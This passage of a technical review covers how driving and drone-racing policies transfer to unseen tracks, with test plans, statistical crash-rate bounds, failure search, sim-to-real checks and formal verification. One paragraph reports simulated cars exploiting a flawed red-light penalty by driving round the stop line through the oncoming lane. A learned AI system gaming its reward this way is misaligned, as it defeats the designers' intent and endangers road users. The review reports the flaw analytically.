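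The 69.8% success rate therefore mostly measures performance within the training distribution. The other nine tracks were designed by people, and Green and colleagues do not report a separate success rate for them. They list other kinds of track, moving gates and new obstacles as untested.

About three attempts in ten still failed, even though most of the tracks resembled those in training. Longer training brought no significant improvement. Some of the generated tracks may be close to impossible at racing speed, but Green and colleagues don't report where or why the drone crashed. They note that one crash at full speed often destroys a drone, and that human pilots can usually finish an unfamiliar track on the first attempt.

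The lap times, in seconds, come from four tracks designed by people:

| Track | One policy per track | Generalist | Wang and colleagues | Generalist, real drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 8 | 2.55 | 2.94 | 4.75 | 3.27 |
| Big S | 4.10 | 4.51 | 7.51 | 4.63 |
| Kidney | 2.34 | 3.20 | 4.94 | 3.51 |
| SplitS | 4.70 | 5.14 | crash | 5.28 |

The generalist policy completed every hardware run, flying six laps on each track. A motion-capture system supplied the drone's position, which a drone in an ordinary building would have to estimate for itself.

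Green and colleagues describe the generalist as only 14.52% slower than the single-track policies, but they divide the time difference by the generalist's lap time. Dividing by the single-track time, the usual baseline for this comparison, gives 18% on average, with a range of 9% on SplitS to 37% on Kidney.

They also call the generalist 37.73% faster than the policy of Wang and colleagues, but it isn't clear that their method caused the gain. The comparison uses the lap times that Wang and colleagues had published, and Wang and colleagues' single-track policies were slow too. One took 4.26 s on the figure 8, compared with 2.55 s for the equivalent policy of Green and colleagues. A difference in the drone's settings or the training could explain the whole gain.

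### Which ingredients helped

Green and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones matter. They scored each policy by the inverse of its fastest lap time on each track, counting a failure as zero, and averaged the scores over the 40 tracks. A policy whose fastest lap was 4 s on every track would score 0.25.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.165 |
| With a recurrent network, which has memory | 0.143 |
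| With randomly placed gates | 0.081 |
| Without the penalty on large weights | 0.111 |
| Without the penalty, and tracks never replaced | 0.100 |
| Without the penalty, and tracks replaced at random | 0.097 |

The track generator made the biggest difference, doubling the score. However, the test favours it because most of the test tracks came from the same generator. A fairer comparison would use only tracks designed by people.

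The penalty on large weights raised the score by about half, while replacing tracks at the right moment added only 10%. The replacement rule may also have swapped tracks at nearly regular intervals. Green and colleagues count about 3,000 replacements. From the simplest reading of their training settings, I estimate that each track stayed in use for about 670 updates, slightly longer than the 600 that the correlation covers.

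Memory did not help here, probably because the drone's input already contains nearly everything that determines its next state.

Tests by Green and colleagues suggest that two single-track policies had each memorised one trajectory instead of learning how to fly through gates. In the first test, they added a gate to the figure 8 exactly on the path that a trained policy already flew. The drone needed no new manoeuvre, but it became unstable after the added gate and crashed. In the second, they took a policy trained on the Big S track and flew it on the Kidney track. It turned right after the first gate, as Big S requires but Kidney does not.

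A generalist policy is also a good starting point for a specialist. After further training on a single track, it matched or beat the lap times of a policy trained there from scratch, using 23% as many training iterations. Engineers should then test again for memorisation, since the extra training is on one track.

### Cars that transfer from a single track

Race-car policies can sometimes transfer to unseen tracks without training on varied ones. Stellenbosch University's *Autonomous Racing on Unseen Tracks Using Reinforcement Learning* describes a master's project by Devin Jefferies, who trained an F1TENTH policy on one simulated track and tested it on 50 generated ones. The policy completed every lap at speeds of up to 8 m/s. A baseline trained with the same algorithm, TD3, completed 46.67% of its laps, although it drove at no more than 4 m/s.

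Jefferies had given the baseline policy an extra input, the car's distance from the middle of the track, calculated from the outermost laser beams on each side. He had also added a reward penalty for straying from the middle. Hamilton and colleagues had expected such a penalty to help on new tracks, and this result supports them, though the effect of the penalty can't be separated from that of the extra input.

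On the real car, a policy trained in simulation on a different track lapped in 6.27 s, while one trained on a map of the real track took 6.45 s. The university's account doesn't include the number of laps these times represent.

A car may need fewer training tracks than a drone because the track walls are always in view. One lap contains hundreds of different wall shapes, whereas a drone course has only six to eight gates.

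In Qiao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *End2Race*, simulated F1TENTH cars also trained on one track, but with many different situations on it. The car starts at one of 80 points around the 420 m track, behind an opponent that follows one of three lines at one of three speeds, which gives 720 scenarios. A planner with a map demonstrates how to overtake. The group cloned its successful and collision-free runs, then continued training the clone with PPO on the same scenarios. The table gives the shares of runs without a collision and of runs with a completed overtake:

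| Driver | Training track | Three new tracks | New tracks, unfamiliar opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner with a map | 89%, 86% | 91%, 89% | 94%, 60% |
| Cloning | 83%, 63% | 79%, 70% | 91%, 49% |
| Cloning, then PPO | 98%, 96% | 98%, 97% | 92%, 86% |

New tracks made little difference to either trained policy, but the unfamiliar opponent, a follow-the-gap controller, had a larger effect. Against it, the PPO policy's collision rate rose from about 2.5% to 8.3%, close to the clone's 9.0%. These tests also ran longer and started with a wider gap between the cars, which may explain part of the increase. The clone often failed to catch the other car, so it had fewer chances to collide.

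Driving alone, the PPO policy averaged at least 8.5 m/s on every track. Qiao and colleagues also retested the policy from *Latent Imagination Facilitates Zero-Shot Transfer in Autonomous Racing* (2021), an early attempt at this kind of transfer. That policy, trained inside a learned model of the car and its laser scans, finished all four tracks at about 3 m/s.

A new track is a weak test of transfer if it is easier than the training track. In *Energy-Aware Path Following* (2026), a PPO policy had a smaller path-following error on two unseen tracks than on its training track, but the unseen tracks both have gentler bends. The policy was the most accurate of four controllers on the training track but came third on each new track, behind two classical controllers.

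### Variety from other drivers

Other drivers are a large part of what varies on a road. Self-play simulates them with one policy that controls every vehicle and learns from all their experience.

*Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained at Apple in a simulator called Gigaflow. The policy trained on eight maps, which the simulator randomly stretched, sheared and mirrored, with up to 150 road users at a time. Each road user, from bicycle to truck, had its own reward weights, so some drove cautiously, others ran red lights, and a few drove against the traffic. The policy's input included its own reward weights but not those of the others, so it had to handle drivers whose intentions were hidden from it. Training covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on eight processors.

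This one policy, which had never trained on human driving, beat the best specialised systems on three driving benchmarks without further training. Two of the benchmarks use recorded real-world scenes.

In its own simulator, Gigaflow, the policy averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. On Waymax, one of the benchmarks built from recordings, it collided in 187 of 44,097 scenarios. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues attribute all but five of these collisions to flaws in the benchmark, such as simulated drivers that swerve into the car. Each scenario is shorter than 100 m, so even those five mean at least one avoidable collision about every 900 km. That is over 3,000 times the incident rate in Gigaflow, so the 3 million km figure is a poor guide to performance in other environments.

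Sisask and colleagues tried a similar approach with a map of Tartu in Estonia, where they want to deploy the policy. On a standard set of CARLA routes, their two policies scored 29 and 30 out of 100, against 93 for Gigaflow. Their networks were a tenth the size of Gigaflow's and were trained on 57 and 630 years of driving experience, compared with 9,500. The cars sometimes stopped halfway through tight turns, which the group attributes to training without CARLA's maps.

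Varied training did not correct errors in the reward. Sisask and colleagues penalised cars for crossing a red light's stop line, which covers only the lane entering the junction. In about 16% of the 110 red-light violations they inspected, the car had driven round the line through the oncoming lane.

Self-play is not always necessary. *DriveZero* (2026) compared a policy trained among other kinds of simulated traffic with versions that also controlled up to ten of the other cars. The self-play versions had no consistent advantage, even with twice as many training updates. *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* (2026) uses self-play to train on the target city's map, so its streets are no longer unseen.

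### Does the variety matter more than the method?

Green and colleagues trained drone policies with reinforcement learning, and success was 0.0% or 69.8% depending on the training tracks. Qiao and colleagues kept the racing scenarios the same and changed the method. On new tracks, PPO cut the cloned policy's collision rate from 21% to 2.5%. Both effects are large, but their sizes can't be compared directly because they come from different vehicles and tests.

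Better data also helps imitation. The cloned policy of Sun and colleagues failed almost at once on a new map. Qiao and colleagues also trained their clone on one track, but it lapped three new tracks alone, slightly faster than the planner it had copied. They used about ten times as many examples, and their expert repeatedly left the racing line to overtake and then returned, so the recordings contained recoveries that clean laps lack. Their network also had memory and a speed input, which may explain part of the improvement.

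Training on more tracks does not guarantee transfer. The IL-3 clone trained on three tracks and still failed on hardware. *F1tenth Autonomous Racing With Offline Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2024) found that larger models did best with recordings from several tracks and adapted better to changed vehicle dynamics. A small network may not be able to use the extra variety.

Imitation learning is harder to train on varied conditions than reinforcement learning because it needs an expert for each new condition. A reward such as progress towards the next gate works on any generated track, whereas Green and colleagues consider it impractical to calculate the fastest trajectory for each one. Self-play could remove much of this difficulty by providing varied traffic, and a trained generalist could do so by acting as the expert. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026) takes a step in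 this direction by training camera-based driving policies with DAgger in simulated traffic full of copies of the learner.

None of these studies trained a behavior-cloned policy, a DAgger policy and a PPO policy once on a single track and once on thousands, with the same network and the same safety margin in the expert and the reward. That experiment could settle the question. Until someone runs it, an engineer with a good simulator has more to gain from varying the training conditions than from switching methods and still training on a single track, speed and start position.

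## Measuring transfer before deployment

Training on varied conditions makes transfer more likely, but an engineer still has to test whether a particular policy transfers. The test also needs enough runs. The F1TENTH simulations used thirty per condition, and even thirty runs without a crash are compatible with a crash rate of almost one in ten.

### A test plan

1. Freeze the weights and the software, and write down what will count as a pass.
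2. List the conditions in the operational design domain, with a range for each.
3. Keep some conditions out of training and tuning altogether.
4. Test the training condition first, then change one factor at a time, then several together.
5. Run every test in closed loop, from varied start states.
6. Train the policy again from other random seeds and repeat the tests.
7. Move to hardware in stages, starting slowly and with wide margins.

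For the list in step 2, *Declarative Scenario-based Testing with RoadLogic* (2026) summarizes four levels of scenario description from PEGASUS, a German automated driving project. A functional scenario is written in plain language, such as "a sharp bend on a slippery floor", and an abstract scenario states it formally. A logical scenario gives ranges (friction from 0.5 to 0.9, radius from 1 to 3 m), and a concrete one fixes every value so a simulator can run it.

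Step 3 is easy to violate by accident. If an engineer picks the best of ten networks based on their laps on a held-out track, that track is now part of the tuning, and the final test needs a different track.

A new track also contains much that is familiar. Schwietert (2024), in *Race Car Driver Model*, cloned racing drivers on two tracks and tested the clones on two others, where a straight may look just like a straight from training. To find the parts that were really new, she used the Mahalanobis distance,

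$$\text{MD}(z)=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu),$$

where z describes the current situation in numbers, and μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of those numbers in training. With a single number, this is the squared count of standard deviations from the mean. An engineer can use it to check how much of a test track is actually unfamiliar.

Step 4 needs both parts because factors can do more harm together than the sum of their separate effects. In the earlier example of a car driving head-on towards a wall with a delay of 0.2 s, raising the speed from 1 to 1.5 m/s reduced clearance by 0.1 m. Raising only the delay, to 0.3 s, also reduces it by 0.1 m, but making both changes reduces it by 0.25 m. A policy with 0.22 m of clearance under the original conditions therefore passes each single-factor test but hits the wall in the combined one.

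Testing every combination of factors becomes impractical as the number of factors grows. Five factors with three values each give 11 settings when varied one at a time, but 243 combinations. Once single-factor tests have shown which factors matter, it is usually better to draw values for all the factors at random for each run.

### What to record

| Measure | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Collision-free rate | A parked car scores 100% |
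| Progress along the track | A fast car that crashes late can beat a slow one that never does |
| Lap time | Only completed laps have one, so crashes drop out |
| Smallest distance to the wall in each run | The car may be far from the wall but already sliding |
| Time to collision (distance divided by closing speed) | Hazards that the sensors or the log do not contain |

The last two measures can reveal a thin safety margin before it leads to a crash.

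The record should also include timing. Maghsoumi and Fallah (2026), in *Bridging the Sim-to-Real Gap under Real-Time Constraints in Autonomous Racing*, recommend publishing the whole distribution of delays, because rare spikes can destabilise a fast car. If one control step in 1,000 takes 200 ms longer than usual, the average delay rises by only 0.2 ms, but a lap of 1,150 steps contains about one such spike. They also suggest gradually increasing delay or sensor noise in simulation and plotting when the car loses control. They offer this as a framework and report no new experiments.

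Many studies combine safety and speed into a single score, which can hide crashes. The efficiency measure of Hamilton and colleagues still rewards speed in a run that ends in a crash. When they raised the speed setting from 1 to 1.5 m/s, DDPG's efficiency rose from 2.29 to 2.57 m/s, although DDPG now crashed after about 18 m in every run.

The inverse-lap-time score of Green and colleagues has a similar weakness. Their best drone policy scored 0.165 but failed in three runs out of ten. A policy that finished every track with a lap time of 6.05 s would get the same score and be far better to use near people.

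*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Driving Score of Bench2Drive, a closed-loop test of road driving on 220 simulated routes. The score is the share of the route completed, multiplied by a factor for each offence: 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, and 0.70 for driving too slowly. Under one of the benchmark's two protocols, the factors for slow driving accumulate, so a car that finishes safely but is penalised twice for driving too slowly scores 0.49, while a car that finishes but hits a pedestrian scores 0.50.

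Merged scores are convenient for ranking policies during development. For a deployment decision, the collision rate needs its own column and its own limit.

### Why a low prediction error does not predict driving

Hamilton and colleagues reported cloned policies that had very low error on recorded data but could not finish a lap. The effect of an error depends on when it occurs and whether the next errors cancel it, and average error doesn't measure either.

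A network with a lower mean squared steering error can still drift farther off course. For example, two networks might each steer a car with 0.33 m between its axles at 1 m/s, deciding 20 times a second. The first always steers 1 degree too far left. The second makes independent random errors with a standard deviation of 2 degrees, so its mean squared error is four times as large. If neither corrects its course, after four seconds the first is 0.42 m off its line and the second is typically only 0.11 m off.

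Besides the difference between the states the expert visits and those the policy visits, *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives other reasons why open-loop and closed-loop scores disagree. Open-loop scores often penalise a manoeuvre that differs from the expert's but is equally good, and they usually leave out how other road users would react. They also omit the low-level controller and the simulator's randomness, both of which affect a closed-loop run.

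Wang and colleagues used published results for road-driving systems to compare prediction error, the distance between the predicted and recorded paths, with Driving Score. Across seven systems, the two were only weakly correlated. UniAD had the smallest error but the second-worst Driving Score. They report a rank correlation of −0.36, though the seven pairs they print give −0.14. With so few systems, neither correlation can be distinguished from zero.

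A newer open-loop benchmark, NAVSIM, also checks predicted paths for collisions, road departures and lack of progress. For eight systems, its combined score had a much better rank correlation with the Driving Score, at 0.90. However, the system with the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision scores came third on NAVSIM and fifth in closed loop. Wang and colleagues blame its slow driving, which Bench2Drive penalises. The collision score alone had a correlation of 0.45, perhaps because all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5.

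Schwietert's clone that received an overhead image of the track had a much smaller rise in error on new tracks than one that received a few boundary points. She tested only on recorded laps, so the result doesn't establish that either clone could drive a lap. Open-loop error is a quick way to discard broken networks, but closed-loop runs should decide among the rest.

### How much a clean record proves

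If a policy crashes in a share p of runs, the chance of seeing n clean runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/n}.$$

Any higher crash rate would have produced a clean record less than one time in 20.

| Clean runs | 95% upper bound on the collision rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

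For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. Getting it below 1% takes 299 runs without a collision, or 473 runs if one of them ends in a collision.

The length of each run also matters. Thirty clean one-minute runs add up to half an hour of driving, which is compatible with up to six crashes an hour if the risk is the same in every minute.

The engineer has to fix the number of runs in advance. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, warns that bounds for a fixed sample do not hold if testing stops whenever the result looks good. Suppose a policy crashes in 1% of runs, and after each crash the engineer restarts the count without changing the policy. After about 1,900 runs on average, the count reaches 299 crash-free runs in a row, and the policy appears to crash in less than 1% of runs.

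A passing result is weaker evidence of safety when many candidates are tested, because one may pass by luck. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* (2026) corrects for this in simulated racing with unknown tyre grip. Its planner tests up to 64 candidate manoeuvres at a time, each in 1,000 simulations. For a candidate with no failures, the upper bound on the failure probability is 0.71%, compared with 0.30% if only one candidate were tested.

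In the same paper, a manoeuvre that failed 22 times in 1,000 had an upper bound of 4.1% on its failure rate, so it met the 5% limit. The car then exceeded its tyre force limits when it carried out the manoeuvre. According to the paper, such per-manoeuvre results do not establish a failure rate for a whole lap. If a lap contained 20 independent manoeuvres, each with a 4.1% risk of failure, about 57% of laps would include at least one failure.

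### Comparing two policies

At 1.5 m/s, IL completed 28 of 30 runs without a collision and SAC completed 24. If both policies had the same crash rate, a split of the eight crashes at least this unlikely would occur by chance about 25% of the time (two-sided Fisher's exact test, p ≈ 0.25), so these runs are not enough to show that IL is safer. If the true collision-free rates were 93% and 80%, detecting the difference four times out of five would take about 100 runs per policy.

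Smaller differences between policies take many more runs to detect. *Physical AI* estimates that distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one takes about 356 independent runs per policy. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot hands, reports that 20 runs per policy are too few even when the measured gap is 18 points, because there is still more than a one-in-ten chance that the policy that scored lower is the better one.

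The cone test had the opposite result. SAC completed 29 of 30 runs and IL completed none. If the two networks were equally likely to finish a run, a gap this large would occur less than once in 10¹⁵ repeats of the test. The networks therefore differ with the cones in those positions, but the test doesn't show whether they would differ with the cones elsewhere, or whether the two training methods differ in general.

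Engineers can learn more from the same number of runs by testing both policies on the same scenarios, as *Minimum Sufficient Communication for Independent Behaviour Tree Robot Teams* (2026) does. A paired test then counts only the scenarios in which one policy succeeds and the other fails. Suppose policy A succeeds in 92 of 100 scenarios and B in 82. Treating the results as separate samples gives p ≈ 0.06. If A alone succeeded in 12 scenarios and B alone in two, the paired test gives p ≈ 0.01.

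A sequential test permits stopping an evaluation early because its error rate accounts for repeated looks at the data. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) reports that such tests needed up to 70% fewer runs than standard tests. They also distinguished between policies sooner when they scored partial progress instead of just success or failure.

### What counts as an independent run

These calculations assume that each run is a separate draw from the conditions of interest. DDPG's 30 runs at 1.5 m/s ended after 18.09 m on average, with a standard deviation of 0.29 m, so they were nearly the same crash repeated 30 times. Repeating nearly the same clean lap would be no more informative. *Safe Streaming Flow Planning by Aligning Sampling Dynamics with Execution Dynamics* (2026) reports an F1TENTH test in which the start and goal positions varied by about 2 cm across 100 runs on tracks more than 400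 m long. Such a test covers the planner's own randomness but hardly any variation in driving conditions.

On real cars, runs may share a battery, a floor and a test operator. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* describes a protocol from the Toyota Research Institute in which policies run in random order and operators do not know which one is running. The random order means that a battery that weakens during the afternoon affects all the policies about equally.

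The sample size also depends on the claim. Green and colleagues flew 25 runs on each of 40 tracks, 1,000 in all, but for a claim about new tracks the sample size is 40. Even a policy that never failed on those tracks could, at 95% confidence, fail on up to 7% of tracks from the same mixture. For tracks designed by people, of which there were nine, the bound is 28%.

The same reasoning applies to training. A thousand test runs of one network give a good estimate of how that network drives, but no information about what the next training run would produce. If three networks trained from different seeds all drive well, the 95% upper bound on the share of bad training runs is still 63%. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026), a study of automated robot training, reports intervals over ten separate training trials per task. Ten successes in ten trials are still compatible with a true success rate of 72%.

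An engineer who deploys the tested network unchanged can accept variation between training runs. An engineer who plans to retrain the network for each venue cannot rely on the old test result, and needs either to test each retrained network or to test enough seeds to show that the training process is reliable.

### Looking for rare failures

Simple simulation needs many runs when crashes are rare. If N runs are used to estimate a crash probability p, the relative variance of the estimate is (1 − p)/(pN), a formula that *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) gives for network failures. Estimating p = 0.001 with a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100,000 runs. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes about 800 million simulations of a car at a junction, which took three weeks and produced about 5,000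 failures, or one in 160,000.

One remedy is to split the rare event into more likely steps. The simulator first estimates how often the car comes within 50 cm of the wall. It then restarts many runs from those states to estimate how often the car gets within 10 cm, and restarts from the 10 cm states to estimate how often it crashes. If each step has a probability of 0.1, the crash probability is 0.001, but each estimate only requires sampling an event that happens in about one run in ten.

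Importance sampling instead draws the disturbances x from a distribution q in which failures are common, and corrects for this with weights:

$$\hat p=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf 1[\text{crash}(x_i)]\,\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}.$$

For the earlier car with 6 cm of clearance and a typical sideways error of 2 cm, estimating the crash rate of 0.13% to within 10% takes about 74,000 ordinary simulations. If the simulator centres the errors on 6 cm, half the runs crash, and about 340 runs give the same precision. In practice, a suitable sampling distribution q is hard to find because nobody knows beforehand which disturbances lead to a crash. If q misses one kind of failure, the estimate will usually be too low.

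Learning algorithms can look for such disturbances. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, tested the planner of a commercial self-driving truck in simulation. Another vehicle cuts in ahead, and an algorithm adds errors to the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. They compared three approaches:

- Ordinary random errors caused no collision in 2,000 runs.
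- Adaptive stress testing trains a policy with SAC to cause collisions, with more reward for likelier errors. It caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs, but its failures were all similar.
- Diffusion-based failure sampling trains a generative model on the most dangerous errors found so far, round after round. It caused nine collisions in 300 runs, with much likelier errors and more variety.

The 94.6% measures how well the search works, not the truck's crash rate, which Warner and colleagues don't estimate. Their error model is a deliberately generous limit rather than a measurement of real sensors. Four of the nine collisions were unavoidable because avoiding them would have required braking harder than 7 m/s², which is more than the truck can manage. They attribute the other five to the planner.

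*Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) searches for ways to place three round obstacles on a winding track so that a simulated car crashes. For the F1TENTH policies, a similar search over cone positions would be more informative than 30 runs past the same cones.

The search needs rules about what the opponent may do, since a crash in which it rams the car from behind shows little about the car's policy. *Dynasto* (2026) therefore trains its adversarial driver to cause only collisions that its rules count as valid failures. Once engineers have retrained the policy on the failures a search finds, they need new ones for the next test. A search that finds no failures is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because it may have missed them. Only proof methods, covered in the next section, can rule out failures altogether, and only for the model they analyse.

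### Checking simulated failures against real ones

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026) distinguishes false confidence, when a simulator misses real failures, from false alarms, when it produces failures that would not happen in reality.

Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, checked for both with a full-size car that turns right while a pedestrian hesitates in the road. The procedure carries over to smaller vehicles:

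1. Simulate many variants. They ran 1,294, and in 2% the car came within 2.5 m of the pedestrian, measured between their centres.
2. Choose some unsafe cases, some narrowly safe ones and some clearly safe ones. They chose seven in all.
3. Run each case several times on a test track, here with a pedestrian dummy.
4. Feed the timings recorded on the track back into the simulator, run it several times, and compare the paths.

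Five of the eight real runs of cases that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe, including one collision. Of the 15 real runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 stayed safe. The exception was a run of a narrowly safe case, in which the car passed at 1.94 m instead of the simulated 5.85 m.

One exception in 15 matters because safe cases are far more numerous than failures. If the same shares held for all the simulated variants, 1.3% of them would fail both in simulation and in reality, and about 6.5% would be real failures that the simulator had missed. The real failure rate would then be almost four times the simulated one. This overstates the problem, because Fremont and colleagues chose their cases deliberately, many of them close to the limit. It still shows that an engineer should use some of the scarce hardware runs on cases that look safe.

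In step 4, the simulated paths differed from the real ones by 5 to 11 units on a measure of the worst deviation in metres or seconds, whereas repeated simulations of the same case differed by 1 to 4. The simulator was therefore useful for finding tests but not accurate enough to support guarantees about the real car, as Fremont and colleagues acknowledge.

The ranking of policies can also change between simulation and hardware, which Maghsoumi and Fallah call a performance flip. IL-3 was the safest F1TENTH policy at 1.5 m/s in simulation but crashed in the first turn on hardware. Testing only the safest simulated policy on the track would have missed the clone that worked, so testing two or three candidates is worthwhile.

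Intermediate stages of testing help to locate the cause when results change between simulation and real driving. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compares pure simulation, a real small-scale car connected to a simulator, a mixture of real and virtual surroundings, and fully real driving. If a policy fails as soon as the real car moves under simulated sensor readings, the first thing to check is the vehicle's response. If it fails only with the real laser, the first thing to check is the sensor model.

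Real runs will remain few because they take so much time and labor. Fremont and colleagues needed about eight people for half a day just to set up, and each run then took 10 to 15 minutes. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) aims to get valid confidence intervals by combining a small number of real runs with many simulated ones. One way to do this is to run some conditions in both settings, measure the average difference, and correct the simulated result by it. This reduces the number of real runs needed only if the simulator tends to fail in the same conditions as the vehicle, which the paired runs also test.

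## Verification and run-time guards

Testing covers only the conditions that came up in the test runs. Verification uses a mathematical model of the vehicle and its sensors to cover a whole set of conditions at once. While the vehicle drives, a run-time guard replaces the learned policy's commands when they could lead to a crash. Verification and run-time guards can both fail when their assumptions about the vehicle and its sensors are wrong.

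### Computing every state the car can reach

Reachability analysis starts from a set X₀ of possible start states. With f for the vehicle's response and π for the policy, the set of states after one more step is

$$X_{t+1}=\{\,f(x,\pi(x)) : x\in X_t\,\}.$$

If none of these sets overlaps a wall within the chosen time, then according to the model, no start in X₀ leads to a crash in that time. Computing the sets exactly is generally intractable for nonlinear vehicles and neural networks, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on one of the verification tools. Tools therefore compute a larger set that is certain to contain every reachable state. If this larger set overlaps a wall, the result is inconclusive, because the car may never reach the overlapping part.

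The larger set can grow very quickly. Suppose a car is at most 10 cm from its line, and at each step the policy removes half of the error x with the correction u = −0.5x. A crude analysis bounds x by 10 cm and u by 5 cm, then bounds their sum by 15 cm, ignoring that u always opposes x. After ten steps, the bound is 5.8 m, although the car is within 0.1 mm of its line. Splitting the 20 cm start range into 100 pieces helps, because the analysis can follow the middle of each piece exactly. After ten steps, each piece then extends only 5.8 cm to either side of its middle. Practical tools also track how the action depends on the state, but they still need to split the start range.

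### A proof for a race car

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019), in *Case Study*, tried to verify networks that steer an F1TENTH car through hallways with right-angle bends. They trained the networks with DDPG and with TD3, a variant of DDPG that uses two return estimates. The reward was 10 points for every step without a crash, minus a penalty for steering hard on straights to encourage smooth steering, which is easier to verify. There was no reward for progress. The throttle was constant, with a top speed of about 2.4 m/s.

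The model combines a kinematic bicycle model of the car with a geometric model that calculates which wall each laser ray hits and at what distance. The goal was to prove that a car starting anywhere in a 20 cm band in the middle of a hallway never comes within 0.3 m of a wall in the next 7 seconds, which is long enough for one bend.

The group used the tool Verisig and gave up on a network if the proof took too long even with pieces of 0.1 cm. The table covers the networks that read 21 rays, and its last two columns count collision-free runs on the real car.

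| Training and hidden layers | Networks verified | Real hallway, shiny surfaces covered | Real hallway, unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG, 2 × 64 units | 2 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| DDPG, 2 × 128 units | 0 of 3 | 26 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 × 64 units | 3 of 3 | 28 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| TD3, 2 × 128 units | 2 of 3 | 27 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

With 41 rays, Verisig finished 98 of the 100 pieces of the verification problem for one small TD3 network, but the other two were still running after 24 hours. The pieces took 3.3 hours each on average, or about two weeks of processor time in total, though they can run in parallel. Verification did not finish for any network with 61 rays, and a full scan from this sensor has 1,081.

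The neural network accounted for only about 10% of the computing time. The laser model was harder, because a ray near a corner may hit either of two walls, and the tool has to follow both cases. Rays almost parallel to a wall also magnify small uncertainties. If the wall is 1 m away, a ray 75 degrees from the perpendicular travels 3.86 m to reach it, and a ray at 76 degrees travels 4.13 m.

Hamilton and colleagues' controller would need retraining before Verisig could verify it, even though it takes only nine distances as input. Verisig accepts only networks with smooth activation functions, and the controller's are not smooth.

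The proof covers one bend and assumes the car starts below its top speed. It can't simply be repeated for the next bend, because the car enters that one faster. An engineer would have to show that the car leaves each section of track in a state covered by the proof for the next section. Ivanov and colleagues suggested this approach for longer runs but did not carry it out.

### Where the real car broke the assumptions

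The real hallway had the same dimensions as the model, but some of its surfaces were reflective. When a ray reflects away, the sensor detects no obstacle in that direction. The cars completed 76 of 120 runs without a collision in the unchanged hallway, and 109 of 120 with most of the reflective surfaces covered.

Ivanov and colleagues' results do not support their conclusion that verification is strongly correlated with safe driving when the laser model is accurate. In the covered hallway, the seven verified networks had 64 clean runs out of 70 (91%), and the five unverified ones had 45 out of 50 (90%). In the unchanged hallway, the two verified DDPG networks crashed in 18 of 20 runs. The proofs were about a model in which every ray returns the true distance, and even the covered hallway did not always meet that condition.

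The difficulty of the proof may be more informative. The five networks that Verisig could handle in pieces of 0.5 cm had 45 clean runs out of 50 in the unchanged hallway, while the two that needed pieces of 0.2 cm had two out of 20. A network that needs small pieces often has steering that changes sharply with small changes in its input. However, the first five were all trained with TD3 and the other two with DDPG, so the training algorithm could also explain the difference.

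The group reproduced the failures in simulation by removing five rays near the bend. With those rays missing, one verified DDPG network drove safely in only 24% of simulations, compared with 75% and 83% for two TD3 networks. The same DDPG network had failed all ten runs in the unchanged hallway. The group could not train a network with either algorithm that coped with such faults.

### Larger problems and cameras

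Later tools compute tighter sets. The tool in the 2026 tutorial bounds each step from one state to the next as a single computation, so it accounts for the relation between state and action. *Closing the Loop* (2026) applies branch and bound to networks that control nonlinear systems, repeatedly splitting the pieces whose bounds are too loose.

Camera-based policies are still hard to verify. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) notes that closed-loop tools assume the network's input is a short list of state variables. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a model of the images it could produce. Geometric bounds on these images work well for runways and lane markings but poorly in less structured places. Designers build learned image models to produce varied images, but a proof needs a narrow set for each state. An engineer who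 wants a proof today is therefore better off using a small network with few inputs.

### Statistical guarantees for new environments

Reachability needs a model of the particular track. Anirudha Majumdar and co-authors took a different approach with PAC-Bayes control, which bounds a policy's average cost in new environments drawn from the same distribution as the training ones. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) Let the cost of a run be 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and let N be the number of training environments. With probability at least 1 − δ,

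$$C_{\text{new}}(P)\;\le\;C_{\text{train}}(P)+\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0)+\ln(2\sqrt N/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

P is a probability distribution over policies, and the vehicle draws one policy from it for each run. P₀ is a distribution fixed before training on the training environments, and KL measures how far training has moved P from P₀. If a policy crashes in 5% of 1,000 training environments, KL is 10 and δ is 0.01, the bound is about 15%. With 100 environments it is about 35%, and with 10,000 about 8%.

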